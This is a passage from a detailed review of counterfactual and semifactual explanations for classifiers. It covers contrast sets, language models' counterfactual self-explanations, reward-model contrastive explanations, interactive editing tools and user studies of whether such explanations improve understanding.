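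Crowd workers judged that 76% to 86% of Polyjuice's sentences, depending on the task, were likely written by a native speaker. The rest may be out-of-distribution inputs.

### Edits that should flip the label and edits that should not

To find out whether a classifier is right to flip, someone has to decide what the correct label is after the edit.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) tests classifiers on edits that should flip the label. Experts slightly edit a test-set example so that its correct label changes, without looking at any model's output. The edited versions form the example's contrast set. A classifier is consistent on the set if it labels the original and every edited version correctly.

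On film reviews, the language model BERT, trained as a classifier, correctly labelled 93.8% of the ordinary test reviews and 84.2% of the altered ones. It labelled both reviews correctly in 77.8% of the 488 pairs. The two reviews in a pair have opposite correct labels, so getting exactly one right means giving both the same label. If BERT's accuracy on the 488 originals was also about 94%, it gave both reviews the same label in about 22% of pairs and almost never got both wrong. In that case, more than a fifth of the edits reversed the review's meaning without changing BERT's label, which makes them semifactuals for the classifier.

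People did about equally well on original and altered reviews (94.3% and 93.9%), so the altered reviews were not simply harder. On a task of judging whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs, a model with 76% accuracy on the original test was consistent on only 30% of the contrast sets.

Invariance tests check whether a classifier's label stays the same after an edit that should not change it. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced them in 2020 as part of CheckList, a method for testing language software. A tester might swap one person's name for another or add a typing error, and any change of label counts as a failure. The test compares only the classifier's two outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct label, only that the edit preserves it.

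Here are both kinds of test on "It is great for kids", with an imaginary classifier that labels the original positive:

| Edited sentence | Correct label | Classifier's label | For the classifier, the edit is a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is not great for kids. | negative | negative | counterfactual | passes the contrast test |
| It is great for no one. | negative | positive | semifactual | fails the contrast test |
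| It is great for children. | positive | positive | semifactual | passes the invariance test |
| It is graet for kids. | positive | negative | counterfactual | fails the invariance test |

The second row comes from Wu and colleagues, who suggest that people writing such edits by hand would think of "not great" but might miss "no one". The two tests are complementary, because a classifier that labels everything positive passes every invariance test, and one that reacts to any change can pass many contrast tests. Failures are more informative than passes, because nobody can write out every sentence close to the original. As Gardner and colleagues put it, contrast sets have only "negative predictive power".

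### Asking the model itself

A language model can act as a classifier if its prompt asks it to choose from a fixed set of answers. It can also write, so it might be able to state its own counterfactual, with no need for a separate editor or search. Researchers test this in three steps:

1. The model classifies a text.
2. It receives a request to edit the text, usually as little as possible, so that it would give a different answer.
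3. It classifies the edited text in a fresh session, where it can't see the earlier exchange.

The counterfactual is valid if the answer in step 3 is the one requested in step 2.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran this test on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The table shows results for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, and the range across all seven. In this experiment, the prompt asked for a revised text but did not require the smallest change. An edit size of 0% means the text was unchanged. The figures cover only edits that were valid in a fresh session.

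| Task | Valid, fresh session | Valid, earlier exchange visible | Edit size | Range across models, fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as a loan | 90% | 77% | 30% | 33–90% |
| Income above $50,000, from census data | 67% | 99% | 9% | 0–100% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 88% | 71% | 48% | 65–88% |
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 94% | 86% | 42% | 42–99% |
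| Natural language inference | 87% | 69% | 38% | 23–91% |
| School mathematics problems | 13% | 61% | 5% | 0–13% |

The mathematics task required a problem with a particular new answer, which is harder than switching between two or three labels. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B had correctly answered 16 to a problem about a box of sweets and was asked to change the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the changed problem in a fresh session, it answered 26.

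The session has to be fresh because the earlier exchange contains the answer the model was supposed to produce. In the third column, where that exchange was left visible, the model often gave that answer on the mathematics problems. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, went from 0% to 86%. The effect can also go the other way, as Llama's results on the other tasks show.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues conclude that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often, but their figures suggest the opposite. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six tasks. In a fresh session, the larger model produced valid counterfactuals more often in 12 of the 18 comparisons and less often in 5.

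### Valid or minimal, but seldom both

A model can easily produce a valid counterfactual by replacing a complaint with praise. It is harder to judge whether an edit is close to the smallest one that would change the classification, because nobody can check every possible sentence. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by turning small tables into text. Their models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease, from descriptions with two to four features. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible descriptions, so the researchers could run each model on all of them and map its entire decision boundary.

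They measured distance by taking the change in each feature as a share of its range and averaging over the features. Suppose a model predicts that a house with 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 2 floors and 3,000 square feet costs less than $1.5 million. The nearest house that flips the prediction is the same except that it has 6,000 square feet, which puts it at a distance of 0.08. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the data, with 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors and 10,000 square feet, the distance is 0.64. The excess distance is the difference between the two, 0.56.

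The seven models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. When prompted only for a counterfactual, o3 always gave a valid one, but the average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When the counterfactual had to be an expensive house, o3 gave the largest house in the data 46% of the time. Across all models and tasks, only 3% of the answers were a nearest counterfactual.

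When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the models often made changes too small to alter the classification. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Only about 40% of o3's answers were valid, but those were now very close to the boundary, with an excess distance of 0.02 or less. Exact matches rose to 15% on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

An edit that is larger than necessary can yield a true explanation that gives the user almost no information, such as "I would have said expensive if it were the largest house possible". An edit that is too small leaves the classification unchanged, so it is a semifactual that the model has presented as a counterfactual, and a user who believes it will put the decision boundary in the wrong place.

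Mayne and colleagues checked whether simpler causes could explain the failures. Random variation in the model's answers is not enough, because 91% of Llama's invalid counterfactuals on the income task stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Trouble with the distance measure can't explain them all either, since o3 always picked the nearest of four houses when asked to. In 30 reasoning transcripts from a DeepSeek model, they found no attempt by the model to predict its own answers, and the model often referred to the classifier as if it were another system. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

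These tasks are artificial, and a model's decision boundary may be less orderly on real text. But they are about as easy as such tasks can be, with at most four features to change.

### What the 2026 results add

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, published in September, returned to ordinary text with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and decided whether one text entailed another. The prompt asked for minimal changes. These are the results for six of the models, where a closeness of 1 means an identical text:

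| Model | Reviews flipped | Closeness, reviews | Entailment answers flipped | Closeness, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 0.50 | 22% | 0.75 |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 0.70 | 65% | 0.76 |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 0.88 | 87% | 0.78 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 0.61 | 53% | 0.76 |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 0.73 | 80% | 0.79 |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 0.78 | 94% | 0.77 |

The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. It can't keep rising at that pace, and Qwen's 32B model already did about as well as the 72B one.

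Larger models also made more of their changes in passages that people had marked as evidence for the label. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. This is weak support, because a model can depend on words that no person would mark, as the classifier that followed the rating did.

They also tried having the model first list the words responsible for its answer and then change only those. Of the three prompts they compared, this one usually produced the closest edits and the best agreement with people. But an explanation can look better while describing the model's behaviour less accurately. Compared with the basic prompt, this one raised the flip rate in 11 of 20 settings and lowered it in the other 9, which included every test of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters or more.

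These results show that large language models usually produce a valid counterfactual when asked for one in a simple two-class task. They are consistent with the finding that models miss the nearest counterfactual, because an edit can be close to the original even when a closer one would also change the classification. For example, an edit that changes a fifth of a review counts as fairly close here, even if changing "7/10" to "4/10" would have been enough. The Llama and Qwen models date from 2024, and those in Mayne and colleagues' study date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

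Running such a counterfactual once in a fresh session shows whether it changes the classification. A program can also use the result to improve the next attempt. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) have a language model revise its edit repeatedly, using feedback that includes the classifier's confidence and the importance of individual words. They report a better balance between validity and small edits than three earlier methods achieved. The method requires a search, which self-explanation was supposed to replace, but it checks its answers against the classifier.

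### Explaining the models that score answers

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which gives each answer a score meant to reflect what people prefer. A single score is hard to interpret, but a reward model also implicitly ranks any two answers to the same prompt. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) treat this ranking as a binary classification.

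If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and y₊ and y₋ are the preferred and rejected answers, then r(x, y₊) > r(x, y₋). A rewritten version y₊′ of the preferred answer is a counterfactual if r(x, y₊′) < r(x, y₋), and otherwise a semifactual. For example, if the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, a vaguer version of the preferred answer that scores 0.7 is a semifactual, and a version that encourages cheating and scores −0.5 is a counterfactual.

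To produce the rewrites, Jiang and colleagues chose 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For each attribute, the language model GPT-4o found the relevant words in an answer and then rewrote the answer based on them, making the preferred answer worse or the rejected one better. This produced counterfactuals for both answers in 69% and 80% of comparisons on two datasets, and in 33% on a third, which has much longer answers. Two other rewriting methods never did so in more than 26% of comparisons.

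Counting how often each attribute causes a flip gives a profile of the reward model. On a dataset about harmful requests, one of the three reward models reacted most to changes in harmlessness, sensitivity, neutrality and whether the answer avoided the question. It was the only one trained on that dataset, which suggests that the profile reflects a real property of the model.

The same model preferred an answer that avoided helping a user bet on dog fights. Rewriting that answer to encourage the discussion lowered its score, as it should, but making it disrespectful or adding false information raised its score. The last two rewrites are semifactuals because the model still preferred the answer, so listing only rewrites that reversed the model's preference would have missed the fault. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespectful rewrites in larger reward models with 8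 billion parameters.

In another case, two reward models both preferred an answer that refused to identify the owner of a phone number. The first model's preference flipped when GPT-4o made the refusal less appropriate, relevant, assertive, sensitive or informative. The second's flipped only when the refusal became less sensitive or informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its choice, because it responded to the privacy risk rather than to the manner of the answer. This is plausible, but a model that preferred the refusal only narrowly would also flip more often, so a fair comparison should include the models' scores.

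## How do users ask these questions by editing the input themselves?

Someone who doubts a classification often has a particular change in mind. They may wonder whether a classifier would still label a picture "dock" if the boats in it had no masts. An editing tool lets them make that change themselves and see the new output, whereas the earlier methods use an algorithm to choose the change.

### Brushing out part of a photograph

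Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation*, built such a tool for photographs. It runs two small neural networks in a web browser, so results appear almost at once. A session goes like this:

1. The user opens a photograph and reads the classifier's five highest class scores.
2. The user brushes over a region, such as an object.
3. An inpainting algorithm fills the region.
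4. The classifier runs on the edited picture, and the tool lists the new top five scores for comparison with the old ones.
5. The user brushes out something else, or asks for a heatmap of the regions that matter most to the classifier.

One photograph shows cars driving past boats at a dock, and the classifier correctly labels it "dock". When the user replaces the masts of a couple of boats with sky, the top class becomes "ocean liner", although the boats are still at the dock. In another photograph, removing a person changes the top class from "water bottle" to "concert".

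The classifier can also keep its label after a surprisingly large edit. In a picture of a baseball player throwing a ball, the user replaces the ball, the glove and the base with brown dirt. The scores change, but the classifier still labels the picture as a baseball player. Removing all three objects together gives a stronger semifactual than removing each one separately, because any object left in the picture might have been enough to produce the label.

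The dock example is harder to interpret. The edit certainly caused the flip, but the classifier may have reacted to traces of the inpainting rather than to the missing masts. Brushing out a similar shape in empty sky would test this.

Cabrera and colleagues let users choose the region because people pick out meaningful things, such as masts, whereas a grey square or an automatically drawn segment may cut across several objects. This makes the answers easier to understand, but users won't test regions they don't think of.

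*Interaction as Explanation* (2024) presents a web prototype that lets users paint on a picture and erase parts of it. Users could, for example, give a fly a bee's stinger, which they couldn't do by erasing alone. The experiments covered only five images, so they demonstrate the idea but don't show how well it works in general.

### Moving sliders in a table

Records in a table are easier to edit than photographs. In Google's What-If Tool, released in 2018, a user selects a record, types in new values and runs the model again. The tool can also find the record's nearest unlike neighbour. The user can then copy the neighbour's values into the record one by one, as NICE does automatically.

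*An Interactive Interface for Feature Space Navigation* (Cappuccio, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) adds a preview so that users don't have to guess which values to try. Each feature has a slider, coloured at each point according to the model's score there. The program computes these scores by changing one feature at a time, keeping the others at their current values, and running the classifier. Twenty features with ten values each take 200 runs, whereas trying every combination would take 10²⁰. The program recalculates all the colours each time the user moves a slider.

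The refused applicant from the earlier examples has an income of 40, a credit score of 500 and a loan of 70. If the sliders allow an income of up to 80, a credit score of up to 600 and a loan as small as 40, moving any one slider on its own doesn't lead to approval, though the shading shows which direction helps. If the user moves the loan to 40, the applicant's score rises from −1.9 to −0.4. The income slider now shows approval from 50 upwards and the credit slider from 540, so the user has found two joint changes without searching through all the pairs.

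Cappuccio and colleagues describe a similar session with the German credit data. The user first lowers the loan amount, but the model still rates the applicant a bad risk. The user then changes the loan's duration, and the rating becomes good. The first step gives a semifactual and the second a counterfactual. But the amount is still at its lower value when the rating changes, so the user would have to restore the original amount to find out whether the new duration is enough on its own.

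Cappuccio and colleagues argue that users should choose the changes themselves because an algorithm's distance function doesn't account for how hard a change is for a particular person. It typically treats a raise of £300 as equally difficult for someone earning £1,000 and someone earning £3,000, and it ignores which jobs are available nearby. This is a good reason to let applicants look for their own way to get approved. It is less relevant to someone who wants to know what the classifier relies on, since a change can be informative even if nobody could make it. The tool also relies on users' common sense to judge whether a change is plausible. Cappuccio and colleagues had not yet tested it with users, and say they need to.

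### Redrawing faces and flowers

Some questions about pictures require changing a colour, shape or expression, which users can't do by brushing something out. For these, *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (Kirchler, Graf and colleagues, 2021) uses an image generator that builds a picture in layers from a code. The program first finds a code that reproduces the query. The user then chooses reference pictures, such as faces of a similar age and pose but with more make-up, and mixes their features into the query layer by layer. The program sorts the resulting pictures by the classifier's score, which runs from −1 to 1.

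They tried this on a classifier that labels faces "smiling" or "not smiling". Several kinds of heatmap highlighted mainly the mouth, as most people would expect. But for two of the faces, closing the mouth hardly lowered the score. For one face on which the classifier was very uncertain, darker skin and hair led to a confident "not smiling", while moderate make-up led to a confident "smiling", with almost no change in expression. Heatmaps can't show such effects well because they mark the regions the classifier uses, not the colour changes that would alter its output.

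These effects varied from face to face. The classifier still confidently labelled another face "smiling" when its skin was darkened, and make-up lowered the score of a third. The most striking flips came from a face near the decision boundary, where a small change is enough to change the label. These flips show that skin colour and make-up can affect this classifier's output, but a few hand-picked faces can't show how often they do.

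The edits also had side effects. Darkening the skin and hair in the first face slightly enlarged the eyes, which may have influenced the score. Automatic edits had worse side effects, since increasing "make-up" also changed the shape of the face. Kirchler and colleagues point out that a person can notice and reject such pictures. This is an advantage, but it also lets people reject pictures that contradict their beliefs.

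The tool helped to separate features of flowers that usually occur together. In a classifier that distinguished sunflowers from black-eyed Susans, the shade of yellow in the petals had little effect on the label, but the centre of the flower had a large effect. When the petals were nearly identical, a darker and slightly smaller centre changed the label to "black-eyed Susan". Size alone did not determine the label, because the classifier still labelled some flowers with large centres as sunflowers, while one flower with a small centre was not classified as a sunflower.

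This approach needs a generator that can reproduce the query faithfully. Such generators typically need thousands of training images and work best on standardised images, such as cropped faces or medical scans.

### Does control improve understanding?

Experiments disagree on whether people learn more from an explanation they can control. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier ones. In a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues, sliders improved people's understanding of a system for assessing student applications, but people took longer. A 2022 study by Bove and colleagues found greater satisfaction but no better understanding. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) tested the hypothesis that interactive explanations would improve joint decisions by people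 and AI. People rated the AI's help more highly for some models, but the teams did not outperform the AI alone.

Kölmel and colleagues object that interactive interfaces often give people more information, so any benefit may come from the information rather than from having control. They designed an experiment to separate the two effects. Sixty-four students had 30 minutes to work out how a classifier used five features named A to E, of which only A, B and C affected the class. The abstract names kept participants from relying on what they already knew about loans or medicine.

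Participants selected one of ten queries and used an adapted version of DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals at a time, as often as they liked. A slider for each feature made changes to that feature more or less likely, or ruled them out. One group had fixed settings, another had sliders that a program moved at random, and the third controlled the sliders themselves.

| Average per participant | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
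|---|---|---|---|
| Queries selected plus requests for counterfactuals | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds per query | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Score on a test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

The test asked which features mattered, how the classifier would label new cases and which change would flip those labels. Users with control explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they found the task more frustrating and did no better on the test. Satisfaction with the explanations didn't differ significantly either.

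People with fixed settings rated their understanding highest. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that this reflects an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand a complex system. But this group's test scores were as good as anyone's, so it is equally possible that the other participants underrated what they had learned because they struggled with the sliders.

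With only about 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The classifier was also simple, and scores were already fairly high without any control. More importantly, participants used the sliders to steer a program that generated counterfactuals, and didn't edit inputs directly. The experiment is good evidence that more control doesn't necessarily bring more insight, but it doesn't test a tool like the one by Cabrera and colleagues.

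*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* reports the opposite pattern. People who chose which questions to ask about a model predicted its outputs better than people given a static explanation, but did not feel they understood it much better. The static group received all the information at once, so the benefit probably came from taking it in gradually rather than from having more of it. In both experiments, people's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they understood the model.

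Interactive control may add little for people who already know machine learning. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), 18 machine-learning experts judged whether an image classifier's predictions were correct. In the interactive version, they could direct the classifier's attention to other parts of the picture and see its new prediction, which they did about twice per decision. They were right 73.6% of the time with this version and 72.7% with the static one.

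Vanbrabant and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they tested two tools for reasoning about counterfactuals with 16 computer scientists. One was a static map of existing pictures. The other, LAPEX, is an interactive map on which users can select any point, including the gaps between existing pictures. A variational autoencoder draws a picture for that point, and the classifier labels it. LAPEX substantially improved counterfactual reasoning, although the static map sometimes made the boundaries between classes clearer. The new pictures give LAPEX users extra information, so the comparison has the problem that Kölmel and colleagues wanted to avoid. This hardly matters for a practical choice between the two tools, because LAPEX is designed to produce those pictures.

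### Which changes people test

Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, observed how 24 participants used mock-ups of explanations for a bird classifier. In the counterfactual version, participants could edit the picture directly. Six menus each offered two options for one part of the bird, such as a red or blue wing, which made 64 possible pictures. The predicted species and the explanation changed when an edit affected them.

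Half of the participants found editing the input overwhelming, and 11 struggled to tell apart the effects of different edits. But 20 found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and six used it to correct a misunderstanding of the static explanation. Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the static and interactive versions. Panigrahi and colleagues caution that the versions are not directly comparable, and participants had only about two minutes with each.

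In 61 of 72 trials, participants often tried one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next. This is a sensible way to find out what each edit does, and Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that tools might prevent people from making several edits at once. But someone who only tries single edits sees at most seven of the 64 pictures and can't discover that two parts matter jointly, as income and loan size do for the lender. Tools might do better to start with single edits and then let users keep one while they try the others, as Cappuccio and colleagues' sliders do.

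People also have to decide which features to edit. Suppose the refused applicant believes the lender turned them down because of their income. They try incomes of 60, 75 and 90, and get two refusals and then an approval. The results show that income matters, which seems to confirm the belief. But the applicant never tried a smaller loan, so they don't learn that reducing it to 32 would also have worked.

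In the same way, someone who assumes that a smile classifier looks at the mouth will probably edit the mouth. That test can prove them wrong, as it did for two of the faces in Kirchler and colleagues' study, but it can't reveal the effect of make-up. Kirchler and colleagues accept that confirmation bias may persist in interactive tools, but they argue that users can at least test their hypotheses, which a heatmap doesn't allow.

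Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users may keep editing until the explanation matches what they already believed. A flip that comes after many attempts is weak evidence for the user's original idea, just as a flip is weak evidence when an automatic search can produce one almost anywhere in a picture.

People also seem to use control to narrow their search. In Kölmel and colleagues' study, participants who set the sliders themselves ruled out changes to a feature 33% of the time, compared with 14% under random settings, which the researchers interpret as a way of simplifying the task. Ruling out a feature can be a good test, because if the class still flips, changing that feature wasn't necessary. But if a user rules out a feature because it looks irrelevant, the resulting counterfactuals can't show that it matters.

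A user can reduce these risks by writing down the expected result before each edit and including some edits that should not change the result. Fuzzing can add edits the user would not have thought of. Kölmel and colleagues recommend that interfaces suggest informative edits and explain what each one would test.

### Tutorials that choose the examples

A cognitive tutorial goes further than this guidance, using examples chosen in advance to teach people where a system fails. ShadowBox's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page by a company that sells this kind of training, describes it as something between an instruction manual and a training module. The designers first look for points where users' beliefs about the system differ from what it does. For instance, many people can operate a machine-translation system without knowing when or why it makes mistakes. The designers then condense what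 experienced users have learned, including the system's limits, common errors and workarounds.

*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that examples should be chosen to help users understand a category or a decision boundary, and that random examples may not help at all. If a tutorial on the lender used random applications, most might be obvious approvals or refusals, whereas a pair on either side of the boundary would show where the decision changes.

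A semifactual is useful in a tutorial when people expect a change to affect the label and it doesn't. For the smile classifier, a lesson could show a face that keeps the label "smiling" when its mouth closes, then one whose label flips when the person wears make-up. Learners would see both results without having to think of the make-up test themselves. The 2021 authoring guide for cognitive tutorials by Mueller, Tan, Linja, Klein and Hoffman is part of the collection of explanation methods in XAITK's *Psychological Models of Explanatory Reasoning*.

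The best test of a tutorial is whether people can predict what the system will do next, and Linja designed five studies around this. Four used a classifier of handwritten digits and focused on pairs such as 4 and 9. The full training consists of rule cards followed by practice with feedback. In the test that follows, people predict the classifier's output for new digits. Linja rotated the digit pairs among the training methods so that an easy pair wouldn't favour one method. The fifth study applied the approach to Tesla's driver-assistance software and also measured trust before the training, after it and after the test.

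*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, concludes that a tutorial or an introduction to the whole model can give people a more accurate picture of how it works. One experiment it covers compared several kinds of tutorial with no tutorial for crowd workers trying to spot deceptive reviews.

A tutorial can cover only the limits its designers know about. If they share the users' assumptions, they will leave out the cases that would surprise users. For the Tesla study, Linja therefore collected problems that drivers had reported on social media.

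## Do the answers help people understand and predict a classifier?

Psychologists compared "if only" and "even if" thoughts before anyone tested them on users of a classifier. In *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, McCloy and Byrne (2002) gave 367 students in Dublin a story about an injured Olympic runner who must choose between two legal painkillers. The runner takes the older drug, feels sick and drowsy on race day, and misses a medal by a tenth of a second. The students imagined being the runner and rated, from 1 to 9, how far the choice of drug had led to the failure.

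Some students learned that other athletes had taken the newer drug without side effects, some that it had caused the same side effects, and the rest learned nothing about it. Before giving their ratings, the students also completed a sentence beginning "if only" or "even if", or skipped this step. These are the average ratings:

| Condition | Choice of drug as a cause | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Newer drug had no side effects | 6.23 | 6.78 |
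| No information about newer drug | 5.25 | 5.73 |
| Newer drug had the same side effects | 4.26 | 4.08 |
| Completed "if only" | 5.23 | 5.36 |
| Completed neither | 5.67 | 5.88 |
| Completed "even if" | 4.82 | 5.29 |

Information about the newer drug raised or lowered the causal rating by about a point. Completing a sentence had less effect. Completing an "even if" sentence lowered the rating compared with completing no sentence, but completing an "if only" sentence did not raise it, although the paper's abstract reports that it did. The sentences may have had less effect because students could finish them however they liked, and some wrote about the accident instead of the drug.

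A classifier's explanation is more like the information about the newer drug, because it tells people what would have happened. If the imaginary lender tells the refused applicant that it would still refuse them at an income of 80, the applicant will therefore probably think income matters less. But in the lender's formula, an income of 80 takes the applicant most of the way to approval, so a true semifactual can make someone's beliefs about a classifier less accurate.

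People don't seem to need training to tell counterfactuals from semifactuals. In a second experiment, McCloy and Byrne described several alternatives to a decision, such as other desserts that someone with an allergy could have ordered. People used "if only" for alternatives that would have prevented the allergic reaction and "even if" for those that would not.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

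Causal ratings show that an explanation has changed someone's mind, but not whether they understand the system better. Experiments on classifiers measure three other outcomes: which explanation people prefer, how well they think they understand the system, and how well they can predict its decisions or get good results from it. Only the third outcome shows that people have learned something about the system.

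One experimental design measures both how helpful people find explanations and how well they predict a system's decisions. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, participants first saw a series of cases, such as drivers whom an AI system had judged to be over or under the alcohol limit, and rated how helpful the explanation for each case was. They then predicted the system's decisions on new cases. The four experiments covered familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Familiarity matters because most people know that drinking more puts a driver over the limit, so they could predict many of the decisions without an explanation.

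Such tests have been rare. By 2021, researchers had tested only 21% of 100 published counterfactual methods on users. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) also reports that 7% of papers tested rival methods against each other, and that many of the existing studies had too few participants or unsuitable statistics. Semifactuals have received even less attention. In 2026, Aryal and Keane knew of only one earlier XAI experiment on people's preferences between counterfactuals and semifactuals.

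### Learning to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues, whose method replaces parts of a picture with parts of one from the foil class, tested whether their explanations could teach 26 machine-learning graduate students to recognise birds. In each session, a participant studied nine training pictures of two species and then classified five new ones from memory. The lessons differed only in the feedback after a wrong answer. One version just told participants they were wrong, another added a Grad-CAM heatmap of the region that mattered most, and the third marked the regions that best distinguished the two species.

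Average test accuracy was 71.1% with no explanation, 74.3% with the heatmap and 78.8% with the counterfactual, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the counterfactual and no explanation reached a confidence level of 87%, below the usual 95%. The difference between the counterfactual and the heatmap reached 51%, which is hardly evidence of a difference. Delaney and colleagues estimate that a reliable test would need more than 100 people. Goyal and colleagues also tried the lessons on nine people who knew no machine learning, and accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactuals. This agrees with the main result but adds little to it because the group was so small.

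The study also measured how well people identified birds rather than how well they understood the classifier. Answers were scored against the bird's true species, not the classifier's output, and the classifier was wrong about a fifth of the time. Someone could become good at recognising auklets without learning anything about the classifier's mistakes.

### Feeding aliens

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, introduced an online game that tests whether people can use counterfactuals. The player feeds a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model computes how much the pack grows or shrinks. After every second round, players who get explanations see which choices would have given a better result. Nobody knows in advance what aliens eat, so prior knowledge can't distort the results. In the first experiment, players who saw the closest counterfactuals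 did better than players who saw no explanation. The model outputs a growth rate, not a class, so the game tests explanations for classifiers only indirectly.

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) compared two kinds of counterfactual in a game about feeding aliens. One group of players saw the closest diet that would have worked better. The other saw only diets that occurred in the model's training data, which the paper calls plausible. The hypothesis was that plausible counterfactuals would teach players more about how the aliens' world works. Under the hidden rule, more of plant 2 increased growth, but only if the diet also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5.

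Contrary to what the researchers expected, players who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds (d = 0.69 and d = 1.10). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results; 0.5 is commonly called a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Over the whole game, the difference between the groups was not significant.

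The more successful players were no better at identifying which plants were relevant. The closest group got 2.9 out of 5 right on average and the plausible group 3.2, a difference that was not significant. Guessing would give 2.5. The groups also rated the explanations as about equally helpful. People can evidently learn to act on counterfactuals without being able to state the rule behind them.

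Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a close counterfactual feels more natural because it resembles what the player has just done, and that larger differences may be harder to understand. This seems likely, since a diet from the training data may also change plants that make no difference. But the finding may not apply to loans or medicine, where people know which combinations are realistic and may dismiss an absurd one. The data checks removed 16 of 50 players in the plausible group and only 10 of 50 in the other, so the players remaining in the two groups may not have been fully comparable.

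A third experiment, *For Better or Worse* (2023), varied the direction of the counterfactual. One group of players saw diets that would have given a better result, another saw diets that would have given a worse one, a third saw both, and a control group saw no explanation. Players who saw only better diets did best, followed by those who saw both. Players who saw only worse diets did no better than the control group, and they were worse than those who saw only better diets at identifying which plants mattered.

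None of this showed in the players' opinions. In AIhub's interview *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), Kuhl says that the four groups, including the control group that received no explanations, did not differ in how they rated their experience. An experiment based only on these ratings would have found that counterfactuals made no difference.

### Predicting a system's decisions

Results are more mixed when people have to predict what a system will do. *Features of Explainability* (2022), by Warren and colleagues, tested such predictions with a simulated app that advises people whether they can legally drive. Participants first saw the app's decisions and then predicted new ones. Delaney and colleagues report that counterfactuals improved these predictions compared with no explanation. Warren and colleagues also compared explanations that use categorical features with those that use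 continuous ones. Delaney and colleagues list the type of feature among the factors that seem to matter more than whether people receive a counterfactual.

The type of feature could matter because some features have more possible values than others. If a lender says it would have approved an application with a co-applicant, there is only one other value to consider. An applicant who is told that an income of 87.5 would have been enough still has to work out what happens at other incomes.

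Van der Waa and colleagues found no such benefit in a study that Delaney and colleagues describe as carefully controlled. They simulated an app that advises people with diabetes on insulin. People who saw counterfactuals or examples of similar cases predicted the app's advice no better than people who saw no explanation. People also followed the advice when it was wrong. In medicine, an explanation could do harm if it makes advice more persuasive without helping people to recognise bad advice.

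Cai and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 1,150 people, and also found no benefit from counterfactuals. Participants made quick drawings of everyday objects, and a classifier tried to recognise them. Participants then saw either drawings from the correct class or similar drawings from other classes, such as pears and potatoes for someone who had drawn an avocado. When the classifier had misidentified a drawing, examples from the correct class improved people's ratings of how well they understood the classifier, but the contrasting examples did not. Cai and colleagues thought people may have found the contrasting drawings too surprising. These were existing drawings from several classes, not altered versions of the person's own drawing, so the study provides little evidence about counterfactuals that make one small change.

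Reviewers disagree about the results of an early experiment by Lim and colleagues, in which people learned how a system used three unnamed features. Delaney and colleagues say that every type of explanation improved performance, while Kuhl and colleagues say that people who received "what if" explanations did no better than people who received none.

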